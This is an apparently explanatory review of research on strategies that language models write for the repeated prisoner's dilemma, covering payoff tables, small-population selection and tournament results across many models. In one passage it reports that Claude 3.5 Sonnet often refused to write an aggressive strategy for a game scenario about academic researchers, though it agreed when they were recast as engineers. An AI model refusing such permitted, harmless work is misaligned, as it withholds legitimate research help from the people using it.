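Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, measured the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then had the strategies play one another. An aggressive strategy may defect often without gaining anything from cooperators, so it is not necessarily an exploiter.

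### From a prompt to a payoff

Willis and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in ordinary language, each with one of the three attitudes. GPT-4o then turned each description into a Python function that takes the history of a match and returns the next move. It wrote the code for both models so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. The researchers checked the programs for safety. They fixed bugs when the intended strategy was clear and otherwise had the model write a new strategy.

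They used three styles of prompt. Default describes the game and asks for a strategy. Refine does the same, then asks the model to list criticisms of its strategy and rewrite it in response. Prose first describes one of four scenarios with the same incentives as the game, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, without mentioning the game. The model writes a plan for the scenario, then learns the rules and adapts the plan to them. The scenarios did not hide the game well, because both models still wrote recognisably game-theoretic strategies. One scenario, about academic researchers sharing their findings, was dropped because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The model did not refuse when the researchers were changed to commercial engineers.

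For each prompt style, each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude, or 75 in all. Every strategy played every other in a match of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Willis and colleagues ran this tournament 20 times and calculated the average payoff per round for each pairing of attitudes. They also ran a version with noise, in which each player's move had an independent 10 percent chance of flipping.

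Most earlier experiments asked a model for one move at a time. Willis and colleagues thought this a poor test of strategy, because models choosing single moves had failed to notice even that an opponent was copying them. They had models write whole strategies as programs instead. Writing a plan lets a model reason more abstractly, and many of the programs successfully looked for simple patterns in the opponent's play. Users can also read and test a written strategy before they let an agent act on it. Written strategies need far fewer calls to a model, since one tournament has 2,775 matches and more than five million moves, each of which would otherwise need its own call. In later work on larger groups, Willis and colleagues add that describing a strategy in words before coding it makes the model commit to the strategy before thinking about how to implement it.

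The claim that models play badly when they choose one move at a time is out of date. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models that chose their own moves entered a tournament with 240 classical strategies and matched or sometimes beat the best of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also had models choose each move, and collected almost 32,000 decisions and the models' reasons for them. The better argument for using written strategies is that they resemble a deployment in which a user sets a policy and the agent carries it out. An agent that reconsiders its position before every move might earn quite different payoffs.

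### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Newer models have long since replaced both of these, but their payoffs are the ones available for later work to compare against. The table gives the average payoff per round without noise. The last column shows the result of applying the four-case rule to the cooperative and aggressive types.

| Model and prompt | *a*: cooperative against cooperative | *b*: cooperative against aggressive | *c*: aggressive against cooperative | *d*: aggressive against aggressive | Predicted outcome |
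|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 | Bistable, threshold 22% cooperators |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.20 | Cooperators take over |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.65 | Cooperators take over |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.56 | Bistable, threshold 9% cooperators |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 1.87 | Cooperators take over |
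| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 1.64 | Cooperators take over |

In every row of the table, the aggressive strategies earn more than the cooperative strategies they play against, though sometimes by only a hundredth of a point. The margin is widest for GPT-4o with the Default prompt, where the aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 percent of rounds and their cooperative opponents in 37 percent. A player who defects alone gets 5 points more than its opponent, so this gap of 11 percentage points produces a difference of about 0.55 points per round, which agrees with the table.

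Yet the aggressive strategies earn only 2.09 from these matches, while cooperative strategies earn 3.00 from each other. The cooperative strategies mostly open with cooperation and then play something close to tit for tat, so they cooperate in practically every round among themselves and stop when an opponent defects. Aggressive strategies therefore outscore their opponents but earn less than the population average, which is the comparison that determines selection in the replicator equation. Users might instead judge an assistant by whether it came out ahead of the other side. Aggression could then spread even though it earns them almost a third less than cooperation would have.

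With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Default prompt, aggressive strategies hardly exploit cooperative ones. Both earn about 1.4 when they play each other, so the aggressive strategies hurt their opponents without gaining anything themselves. Aggressive strategies earn slightly more against other aggressive strategies, because some of them try cooperating again after a run of mutual defection.

This is also why the Default prompt leads to bistability. An aggressive strategy from GPT-4o earns 1.81 against its own kind, and a cooperative one earns only 1.55 against it, so cooperators cannot spread while they are rare. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warn in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* that an aggressive population could sustain itself for this reason. The 22 percent threshold is far above the 0.05 percent that the earlier formula gives for tit for tat against constant defection over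 1,000 rounds. Constant defectors earn only 1 from each other, whereas these aggressive strategies sometimes cooperate among themselves.

I would not rely much on the exact threshold. It would have been 15 percent if the aggressive strategies had earned 1.71 from each other instead of 1.81. Running the tournament 20 times averages out the chance within matches, but not the chance involved in writing the 25 strategies.

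*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also found bistability, using a different design. The model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read their opponent's code. It was told to maximise payoff without exploiting anyone (cooperative), with deception where useful (deceptive), or with no further constraint. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. The deceptive programs tried to exploit opponents most often but did not earn much more than those opponents.

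With noise, the payoff tables of Willis and colleagues no longer show bistability, though some of the margins are small. For GPT-4o with the Default prompt, cooperative strategies earn 1.69 against aggressive ones, which earn 1.52 against each other, so cooperators can spread from any starting share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the corresponding figures are 1.53 and 1.51, and with the Prose prompt they are equal to two decimal places. With the Refine prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies earn only 0.03 more than its aggressive ones against either type of opponent.

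Noise lowered the scores of Claude's cooperative strategies even when they played each other. With 10 percent of moves flipped, two agents that always tried to cooperate would earn 2.89 per round, and two tit for tat players would average 2.25. Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than both with the Default prompt, earning 2.07, and with Refine, earning 2.05. With Prose they earned 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that thinking about a real situation helped the model allow for accidental defections, but they also note that the three attitudes had become hard to tell apart.

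Since a strategy's payoff depends on its opponents, Willis and colleagues also entered strategies with each of the three attitudes in a tournament against eleven well-known strategies written by people. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well, and the aggressive ones did poorly. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved markedly after self-critique, both against these opponents and against GPT-4o's other strategies.

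### Newer models and the effect of self-critique

A 2026 replication applied the protocol to four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the Default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies earned 2.982 per round from each other and 1.890 from aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies earned 1.893 from cooperative ones and 1.000 from each other, so they practically never cooperated among themselves. Cooperative strategies therefore earn more than aggressive ones whatever their share of the population. At 10 percent cooperators, they earn 2.00 and the aggressive strategies earn 1.09. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies were bistable with the same prompt.

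Not all newer models favour cooperators outright. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Prose prompt, the population is bistable, meaning that cooperators take over only if they start above about 28 percent of the population. This is higher than either threshold for the older models. Part of the difference between providers may come from how the strategies were coded, because in the replication each provider's own model turned the written strategies into programs.

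The replication also divided the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that both earn the same on average. Across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the ratio ranged from 0.454 to 0.925. Self-critique raised the ratio in all four models, to 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Willis and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-4o and considered it potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the aggressive strategies caught up largely by becoming less aggressive. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the cooperation rates of cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 percentage points with the Default prompt to 16 after self-critique. It fell from 32 to 17 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 63 to 47 in GPT-5.4 Mini and from 61 to 52 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model criticises its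 own plan to always defect, it apparently tends to point out that the plan provokes retaliation.

An aggressive population can be easier to displace even when the ratio is higher. When the three attitudes are equally common, the ratio for GPT-4o is 0.82 with the Default prompt and 0.87 with Refine, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is 0.60 and 0.80. In both models, aggression sustains itself under Default but not under Refine. Refine's self-critique raises what aggressive strategies earn from each other, but it raises what cooperators earn from them by more, so cooperators can invade. The danger that Willis and colleagues describe is more plausible in a small population, where a narrower gap in payoffs leaves more of the outcome to chance.

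### What the averages may hide

The two older and four newer models, with three prompts each, give eighteen tables without noise. In all of them, aggressive strategies earn less from cooperative strategies than cooperative strategies earn from each other. A stable mix requires aggressive strategies to earn more, so none of the tables predicts one.

This holds for the average aggressive strategy, but individual ones may do better. In the population simulations of Willis and colleagues, an agent inherits only its attitude and draws a new strategy from that attitude's 25 before every match. They chose this design to keep selection from favoring some strategies over others with the same attitude, and they mention that some strategies in each set were much more effective than others. The average could easily hide a successful exploiter. If 24 aggressive strategies earned 2.55 from cooperators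 and one earned 3.10, the average would be 2.57, the same as the figure for GPT-4o with Refine. Users who copied that one program, rather than the instruction to be aggressive, would be selecting a type that is not in the table.

An exploiter that defects in every fourth round could form a stable mix with cooperators who tolerate the defections. It would earn 3.5 per round against them, and they would earn 2.25. If exploiters always defect against each other and earn only 1 each, each type earns more than the other when it is rare, and the population settles at 71 percent cooperators. Against tit for tat, which retaliates, the same exploiter earns 2.75, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

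Whether exploiters outearn cooperators depends largely on how many of the cooperative strategies never retaliate. A constant defector gets 5 points per round from an agent that never retaliates and about 1 from a tit for tat player, so it outearns the cooperators only if more than half of them, at least 13 of the 25, never retaliate. A subtler strategy could defect once as a test and keep defecting only if the opponent didn't retaliate. It would gain 2 extra points per round from every unconditional cooperator and lose almost nothing to tit for tat, provided it went back to cooperating and accepted one retaliation. The main risk would be opponents that never forgive, since it would lose about 2 points per round against each of them. It would therefore earn more by testing than by always cooperating if unconditional cooperators outnumbered unforgiving opponents.

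In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common these types are. They asked five models what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times for each situation. The prompt avoided words such as "cooperate" and "defect". GPT-4o's answers amounted to a strategy that never cooperates again after any defection. The other four models also responded to mutual cooperation by cooperating, but were more willing to resume cooperating after a defection.

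Pal and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally, and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect always or almost always. The repeated game between these two types reduces to a single prisoner's dilemma, so exploiters take over. The tables of Willis and colleagues favour cooperation partly because the word "cooperative" in their prompts produced strategies that retaliate. Three of the models in Pal and colleagues' study also defected almost constantly when told to "Maximize your own number of points", an instruction a user could write without meaning any harm.

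A strategy that retaliates can still be too lenient to keep out defectors. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the neutral prompt matched Forgiver, a strategy that defects only in the round after its opponent has exploited it. Claude won twelve of the fifteen tournaments that Pal and colleagues held among the five models' strategies. But a constant defector playing against Forgiver gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for an average of 3, which is also what two Forgivers earn from each other. Forgiver averages only 0.5 against the defector, while two defectors get 1 each. Defectors would therefore spread through a population of Forgivers, very slowly at first, and eventually replace them. A program with access to the whole history could avoid this by detecting that its opponent never cooperates, which Claude Sonnet 4 could not do when it saw only the previous round.

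Pal and colleagues had the five models play matches that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds, and GPT-5 earned more from cooperators than they earned from each other. It cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, while the other four models cooperated throughout. GPT-5 therefore earned 32 from each of them, compared with the 30 they earned from one another. However, they earned only 27 from GPT-5, less than the 28 that two copies of GPT-5 earned from each other. Under selection, GPT-5 would replace the others, and the average payoff would drop from 30 to 28. This case meets the requirement for a stable mix that fails in all eighteen tables, but it does not meet the other requirement, that cooperators do better when rare.

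In the Default tables for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral and cooperative strategies earn within 0.02 of each other when neither opponent is aggressive. Willis and colleagues suspect either that the models could not tell the two attitudes apart in this game or that training had left them inclined to cooperate even when asked to be neutral. Because the payoffs are so close, the shares of the two attitudes can drift, much as unconditional cooperators drift in among tit for tat players. That drift would not let aggressive strategies invade, because the most they earn from neutral ones across the six older tables is 2.63, in a case where neutral strategies earn 2.97 from each other. Drift among individual programs would be more dangerous, because programs that never retaliate could become common while the share of each attitude stayed the same.

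## Selection in small populations until one type remains

The payoff tables show which attitude earns more in a given mix of agents. In a population of a dozen, chance also matters, so the attitude with the lower payoff sometimes takes over. Willis and colleagues tested how often this happens by running their aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents through a Moran process, in which selection continues until only one attitude is left.

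### The Moran process with twelve agents

In each step, every one of the 12 agents plays a match against each of the other 11, and its total payoff is its fitness. The simulation then chooses one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random regardless of fitness. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

These experiments have no mutation, so an attitude that disappears cannot come back, and every population ends with a single attitude. Each percentage is therefore the chance that an attitude takes over the population. Willis and colleagues added mutation only in their later simulations with hundreds of agents.

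With two types, the chance of takeover follows from the payoffs. Suppose i of the N agents are of type A, with fitness f_i each, and the rest are of type B, with fitness g_i each. Type A gains an agent when the process copies an A and removes a B, and loses one when it copies a B and removes an A. There are i(N − i) such pairs either way, so a gain is f_i/g_i times as likely as a loss. Write r_i for g_i/f_i, let q_0 = 1, and let q_j be the product r_1 × r_2 × … × r_j. In the formula that Knight and colleagues use, type A then takes over from i agents with probability

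(q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(i−1)) / (q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(N−1)).

If both types always earn the same, every q equals 1 and the probability is i/N, which is the starting share. This is the baseline for judging any result. For example, an attitude that starts with a third of the agents has an advantage if it takes over in half of the runs and a disadvantage if it takes over in a tenth.

Running selection until one type remains would hide a stable mix if there were one. In the snowdrift game with payoffs 3, 2, 4 and 0, a large population settles at two thirds cooperators. Among 12 agents, the two types earn the same when there are 7 cooperators, and selection tends to return the population to that number. Yet the formula gives cooperators a 92 percent chance of taking over when they start as half the population. The payoffs favour exploiters whenever there are more than 7 cooperators, so the last few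 exploiters disappear by chance. Anyone who saw only the final populations would wrongly conclude that cooperators drive out exploiters.

The starting share would hardly matter in this game. Cooperators take over with probability 89 percent starting from 4 cooperators and 94 percent starting from 8. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) explains that the population spends most of its time near the resting point, so its makeup at a given moment has little effect on which type eventually takes over.

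How long one type takes to take over is a better clue to whether a mix is stable than the fact that it eventually does. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring call takeover slow or fast by comparison with a population of N agents who all earn the same. In that population, a lone newcomer's type, if it takes over, does so after N(N − 1) replacements on average. They found that takeover is slow when theory predicts coexistence and fast when at least one pure population is evolutionarily stable. For 12 agents, the average is 132 replacements when everyone earns the same, and their formula gives 219 for the snowdrift game. The gap is modest at this size but widens rapidly as the population grows.

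A stable mix can be easier to see in a large population. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) applied the Moran process to 10,000 simulated customers, each using one of two strategies for switching queues. Starting from equal numbers, ten runs of 50,000 steps all settled around the share that the replicator equation predicts. Neither strategy took over, which is unsurprising because 50,000 steps amount to only five replacements per customer. The better evidence for a stable mix is that all ten runs moved from one half to around the same share.

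In the one run that Willis and colleagues show in detail, the population began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. It lost its neutral agents first and was entirely aggressive after 29 replacements. With equal payoffs, an aggressive takeover from eight agents would take about 73 replacements on average, so nothing in this run suggests that payoffs were keeping the population mixed. A single run is weak evidence, though, and the published tables list how runs ended but not how long they took.

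### Endings for ten models

Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times per condition, with and without the 10 percent noise, starting either with four agents of each attitude or with eight aggressive agents and two with each of the other attitudes. The replication by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) that supplied the previous section's payoffs for the newer models used 500 runs per condition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did the same for models from four Chinese laboratories. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents under the Default, Prose and Refine prompts, in that order.

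| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
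| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9, 13, 16 | 42, 40, 38 | 37, 48, 44 | 75, 72, 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1, 14, 12 | 44, 31, 29 | 19, 36, 43 | 77, 67, 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2, 18, 13 | 28, 31, 25 | 17, 57, 38 | 59, 63, 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8, 21, 23 | 35, 41, 35 | 45, 70, 55 | 72, 80, 66 |

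From a balanced start without noise, aggressive agents took over in at most 27 percent of runs in each of the thirty combinations of model and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro after self-critique had the highest rate. This is the most consistent result of the three studies, and it held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their successors.

It is less clear whether cooperative or neutral agents win instead. Cooperative endings were the most common in four of the six older combinations and in ten of the twelve that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in the first replication. In the other two, neutral endings led. But the two were often nearly tied. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, neutral endings led by four runs in 500, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same prompt, cooperative endings led by 49 percent to 48. Cooperative and neutral agents usually earn nearly the same, so which of them wins is largely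 a matter of chance.

GPT-5.4 Mini after self-critique is an exception, with 70 percent cooperative endings, 26 percent neutral and 4 percent aggressive. Its cooperative strategies earned 2.85 per round from each other and 2.31 from neutral ones, so the neutral strategies were a distinct type in this case.

The first version of the study gave a count of nine instead of ten. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's collections of strategies had been cut short during generation and held 21 and 7 programs instead of 75. With full collections, one of the two combinations changed from a neutral lead to a cooperative one.

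*Not a Monolith* shows that such counts shift easily. For the Chinese models, cooperative endings led in six of the twelve combinations, and neutral endings led or tied in the rest. Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini turn every laboratory's written strategies into code, then had DeepSeek V4 convert eight of the 75 strategies in each collection again. In this check, the lead changed in five of the twelve combinations, always between cooperative and neutral, and the number of cooperative leads rose from six to nine. Aggressive endings changed by at most four percentage points. The study compares its count with the uncorrected nine for Western models. Even against ten, the difference is no reason to think the Chinese models cooperate less.

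Aggressive agents took over about equally often in the two groups. Without noise and from a balanced start, they took over in an average of 13 percent of runs across the twelve combinations for the four newer Western models, and 12.5 percent for the Chinese ones. From an aggressive majority, the average was 42 percent in both groups. Individual laboratories differed more. With the Default prompt and a balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 percent for Kimi K2.5, 8 percent for GLM-5.1 and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory matters more than the country, and tentatively describes Qwen and Kimi as resistant to takeover and GLM and DeepSeek as prone to it.

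That grouping depends on the absence of noise. With the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive endings rise from 1 to 44 percent when moves can flip, the highest figure for a balanced start in the table. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated in the noiseless game, and within each attitude all 25 strategies had practically the same cooperation rate. Each set is close to a single program written 25 times, so we may learn little from its results about what else the model could write.

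Running the process 500 times reduces the standard error of a percentage to about two points, and by that measure many differences between models are far too large to be chance. But the extra runs, like repeated tournaments, don't account for the chance involved in writing the strategies. This is a general weakness of the comparisons, so Zúñiga Bolívar limits the conclusions about the first four models to the strategies tested.

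How much an aggressive ending lowers payoffs also varies between collections. Self-critique raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive endings from 12 to 59 percent when aggressive agents started in the majority, but it also raised aggressive agents' payoff against one another from 1.00 to 2.43 per round. These changes roughly offset each other, so the expected average payoff after a run is about 2.7 with or without self-critique, counting neutral agents as cooperators.

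### An even start for GPT-4o

The highest aggressive figure that Willis and colleagues report, 66 percent, is for GPT-4o with the Default prompt and eight aggressive agents at the start. The payoffs at that point are almost exactly equal. Adding up the average payoffs per round from an agent's eleven matches gives:

- Aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37
- Cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38
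- Neutral: 8 × 1.55 + 2 × 2.99 + 1 × 2.99 = 21.37

The first replacement is therefore random. The copied agent and the removed agent are each aggressive with probability two thirds, so the number of aggressive agents rises by one with probability 2/9, falls by one with probability 2/9 and otherwise stays at eight. Willis and colleagues point out that only aggressive agents remained in 66 percent of runs, which matches their starting share of 67 percent. They infer that aggressive agents have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage when the others make up a third of the population.

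That is true only at the start of the run. Aggressive agents earn 5 percent more than the others when there are nine of them and 5 percent less when there are seven, so whichever side gains an agent first is more likely to gain the next, as expected in a bistable game. If neutral agents count as cooperators, the takeover formula puts the chance of an all-aggressive ending from eight aggressive agents at 61 percent, slightly below their starting share of 67 percent. With 100 runs, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so the simulation results fit both figures about equally well.

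The formula uses the average payoff for every match, which Knight and colleagues warn can be inaccurate when strategies involve chance. Here its predictions closely match the simulations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt, it predicts that only aggressive agents remain in 2 percent of runs that start with four of them and 13 percent of runs that start with eight. The simulations produced 2 and 12 percent. For Qwen3-Max, the predictions are 1 and 20 percent, and the simulations produced 1 and 19. The endings therefore result mostly from the payoff tables and the starting shares, and they add little independent evidence about how the models behave.

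The payoffs of the Chinese models therefore matter more to whether a stable mix is possible than how their runs end. In all twelve of their payoff tables without noise, aggressive strategies earn less from cooperative ones than cooperative strategies earn from each other. The gap is smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro after self-critique, at 2.48 against 2.99. The average aggressive strategy cannot invade cooperators in these tables or in the eighteen for the other six models, so none of the thirty implies a lasting mix of the two attitudes.

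Some of them predict bistability. With the Prose prompt, GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies earn 1.54 against each other, while its cooperative strategies earn only 1.17 against them. In a large population, cooperators must make up about 29 percent before their share grows. This helps explain why, without noise, 70 percent of this collection's populations that start with an aggressive majority end up aggressive, the highest share of any collection.

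### Noise and the starting share

Noise, which sometimes flips moves, raised the percentage of aggressive endings in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Willis and colleagues made. They suggest that noise can mask aggression. A defection after a run of cooperation is surely an attempt to exploit if moves never flip, but with noise it might be an accident. An opponent that hesitates to retaliate for this reason leaves room for restrained exploitation.

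The payoffs suggest that cooperators lost their advantage mainly because they punished one another's accidents. Averaged over the six combinations of model and prompt, noise lowered what cooperative strategies earned from each other by 0.45 per round. It raised what aggressive strategies earned from cooperative ones by less than 0.05.

As payoffs become more equal, a type's chance of taking over moves towards its starting share. For example, with noise, all nine payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after self-critique lie between 1.95 and 2.24, and aggressive agents took over in 37 percent of runs when they started as a third of the population and in 60 percent when they started as two thirds. Across the eight newer models, noise raised the average share of runs in which aggressive agents took over from 13 to 32 percent when they started as a third of the population, and from 42 to 66 percent when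 they started as two thirds. The averages with noise are almost the same as the starting shares, so on average noise removed the disadvantage of aggressive agents without giving them an advantage.

There are exceptions in both directions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies from the Prose prompt, 77 percent of runs with an aggressive majority at the start ended with only aggressive strategies, as did 40 percent of runs with a balanced start. Both figures are too far above the starting shares of aggressive strategies to be chance, so noise gave those strategies an advantage. With GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies, the figures stayed well below the starting shares, at 52 and 14 percent. In the two newer studies, the models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so the results reflect both the accidents and the strategies the models wrote in expectation of them.

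Someone running a service can change the starting share of aggressive agents more easily than the strategies that models write. For the newer models without noise, starting with four aggressive agents out of twelve, rather than eight out of twelve, would have cut the average chance of an aggressive takeover from 42 to 13 percent. But if takeovers are permanent only because nothing reintroduces the losing attitude, the benefit of a good start may not last once users can try new prompts.

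### Why the size of the population matters

With GPT-4o's payoffs, cooperative or neutral agents earn as much as aggressive ones when they make up 24 percent of a very large population, but in a population of 12 they must make up a third. The shares differ because no agent plays itself. If four of the 12 agents are cooperative or neutral, each of those four meets only three others like itself, while each aggressive agent meets all four. Rare cooperators are therefore at an extra disadvantage in a small population.

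The effect is strongest in a population of two, where an agent takes over by outscoring its only opponent. Knight and colleagues tested 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of 2 to 14. With two agents, constant defection was the second most successful strategy and took over in 65 percent of cases on average. In larger populations, the strategies that spread best from a single agent generally never defected first but retaliated when an opponent did.

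The strategies that best resisted newcomers recognised their own kind. Knight and colleagues trained one of these specifically for populations of 12, using an algorithm that kept the strategies most likely to take over. This strategy cooperates twice, defects once, and then continues to cooperate only with an opponent that opened in the same way, a handshake that emerged without being programmed. A population of such agents looks fully cooperative when its members play each other, yet they defect against almost any outsider, including unconditional cooperators. A label such as "cooperative" may therefore be a poor description of what selection has favoured. The agents of Willis and colleagues could not evolve this behaviour, because selection acted on attitudes and left the set of programs fixed.

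Population size can reverse the result when groups share a risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five recent models play a game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a fixed probability known to the players. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. All players in a group face the same catastrophe, so whoever contributed least has the highest expected payoff, unless the group misses the target and the catastrophe is certain.

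Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated others with higher payoffs. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly an equal share. In such a population, an agent's payoff also depends on which group it is in, because groups with more contributors are more likely to avoid the catastrophe.

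The calculation assumes that mutation is very rare, so each model's long-run weight is again the share of time it makes up the whole population, not its share of a mixed population. Still, the result suggests that users who compare their assistants only with others in the same small group could select free riders that would lose in a wider comparison.

### Tournaments that end with several types

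Payne and Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a different form of selection, and their populations ended with several types. In six of their seven tournaments, the starting population had 24 agents, two of each of twelve types. Ten types were classical strategies, such as tit for tat, and two were language models from OpenAI and Google. Each agent played every other agent in every phase. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so they averaged about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds.

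There were five phases, with selection between phases. To update the population, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each type's average score per move by the average over all surviving types, squared the result and multiplied it by the type's current number of agents. They rounded this to a whole number, then added copies of the best type or removed agents of the worst until the population was the right size. The table shows which types were present in the fifth phase.

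| Tournament | Population in the fifth phase |
|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | Win-stay, lose-shift 6; grim trigger 5; Bayesian 3; Gemini, OpenAI, tit for tat, generous tit for tat and gradual 2 each |
| Older models, 25% | Tit for tat 3; prober 1; the other ten types 2 each |
| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian 7; OpenAI 3; Gemini and five classical strategies 2 each; prober and suspicious tit for tat 1 each |
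| Newer models, 25% | All twelve types 2 each |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 16; suspicious tit for tat 8 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player put back | Bayesian and generous tit for tat 4 each; Gemini, gradual and win-stay, lose-shift 3 each; OpenAI, grim trigger and tit for tat 2 each; random 1 |
| Three language models, 10% | Gemini and Bayesian 6 each; Claude 5; OpenAI 3 |

The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku joined the two newer models in the last tournament, which started with 20 agents: four each of the three models, the Bayesian strategy and a random player. The Bayesian strategy estimates which of several simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, and suspicious tit for tat plays tit for tat but defects in the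 first round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call a 25 percent chance of ending an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the population of newer models did not change. Rounding can produce this result without any equilibrium. A type with two agents stays at two unless it scores about 12 percent above the average or 13 percent below it. Twelve types with different scores inside that range would remain at two agents each throughout the tournament, even if one always scored highest.

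Rounding also makes it harder for rare types to grow than for common ones. A type with six agents gains a seventh if it scores just over 4 percent above average, but a type with one agent has to score more than 22 percent above average to gain a second. A stable mix depends on rare types recovering, which this rule makes harder to observe. In most of the tournaments, a type that reached zero could not return.

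Two types survived the 75 percent tournament, Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, but both behaved as exploiters and no cooperators remained for them to exploit. Gemini cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 96 percent and was gone by the third phase. Suspicious tit for tat also opens with a defection and then copies its opponent, so when it meets a Gemini agent, both defect in nearly every round and earn the same.

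In the last tournament, by contrast, all three surviving language models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves. The random player had disappeared by the fourth phase. Selection is weak between agents that nearly always cooperate with each other, so several types may survive simply because they behave so similarly.

In the sixth tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back in every phase. A single random agent remained at the end, while in the comparable tournament without this rule the random players had died out by the fifth phase. If the difference is real, the random player is a small example of a type that persists only through mutation. But random players also lasted until the fourth phase without being put back, and each condition was run only once. Since matches end at random and the models' choices vary, a second run might have finished differently.

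The update rule can find a stable mix in a simpler test. With 24 agents and the snowdrift payoffs, it takes a population of 12 cooperators and 12 exploiters to 15 cooperators and 9 exploiters in two updates. It also takes 22 cooperators and 2 exploiters to that mix in two updates, and both types then earn the same. Five phases can therefore be enough when there are only two types and the payoffs differ widely. Reaching the same shares from different starting points would be evidence of a stable mix, but Payne and Alloui-Cros used only one starting point in each condition.

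*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* extended this kind of tournament to 28 agents, including twelve language models from four providers, but again used five phases. Most of the models kept cooperating even in matches so short that theory predicts defection, and only GPT-5-mini adjusted its play to the expected match length. The paper recommends longer games and deeper tournaments. More phases would help show whether slow changes continue, but a test for a stable mix would also need to vary the starting shares and reintroduce types after they had become rare.

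## Replicator dynamics calculated from games between models

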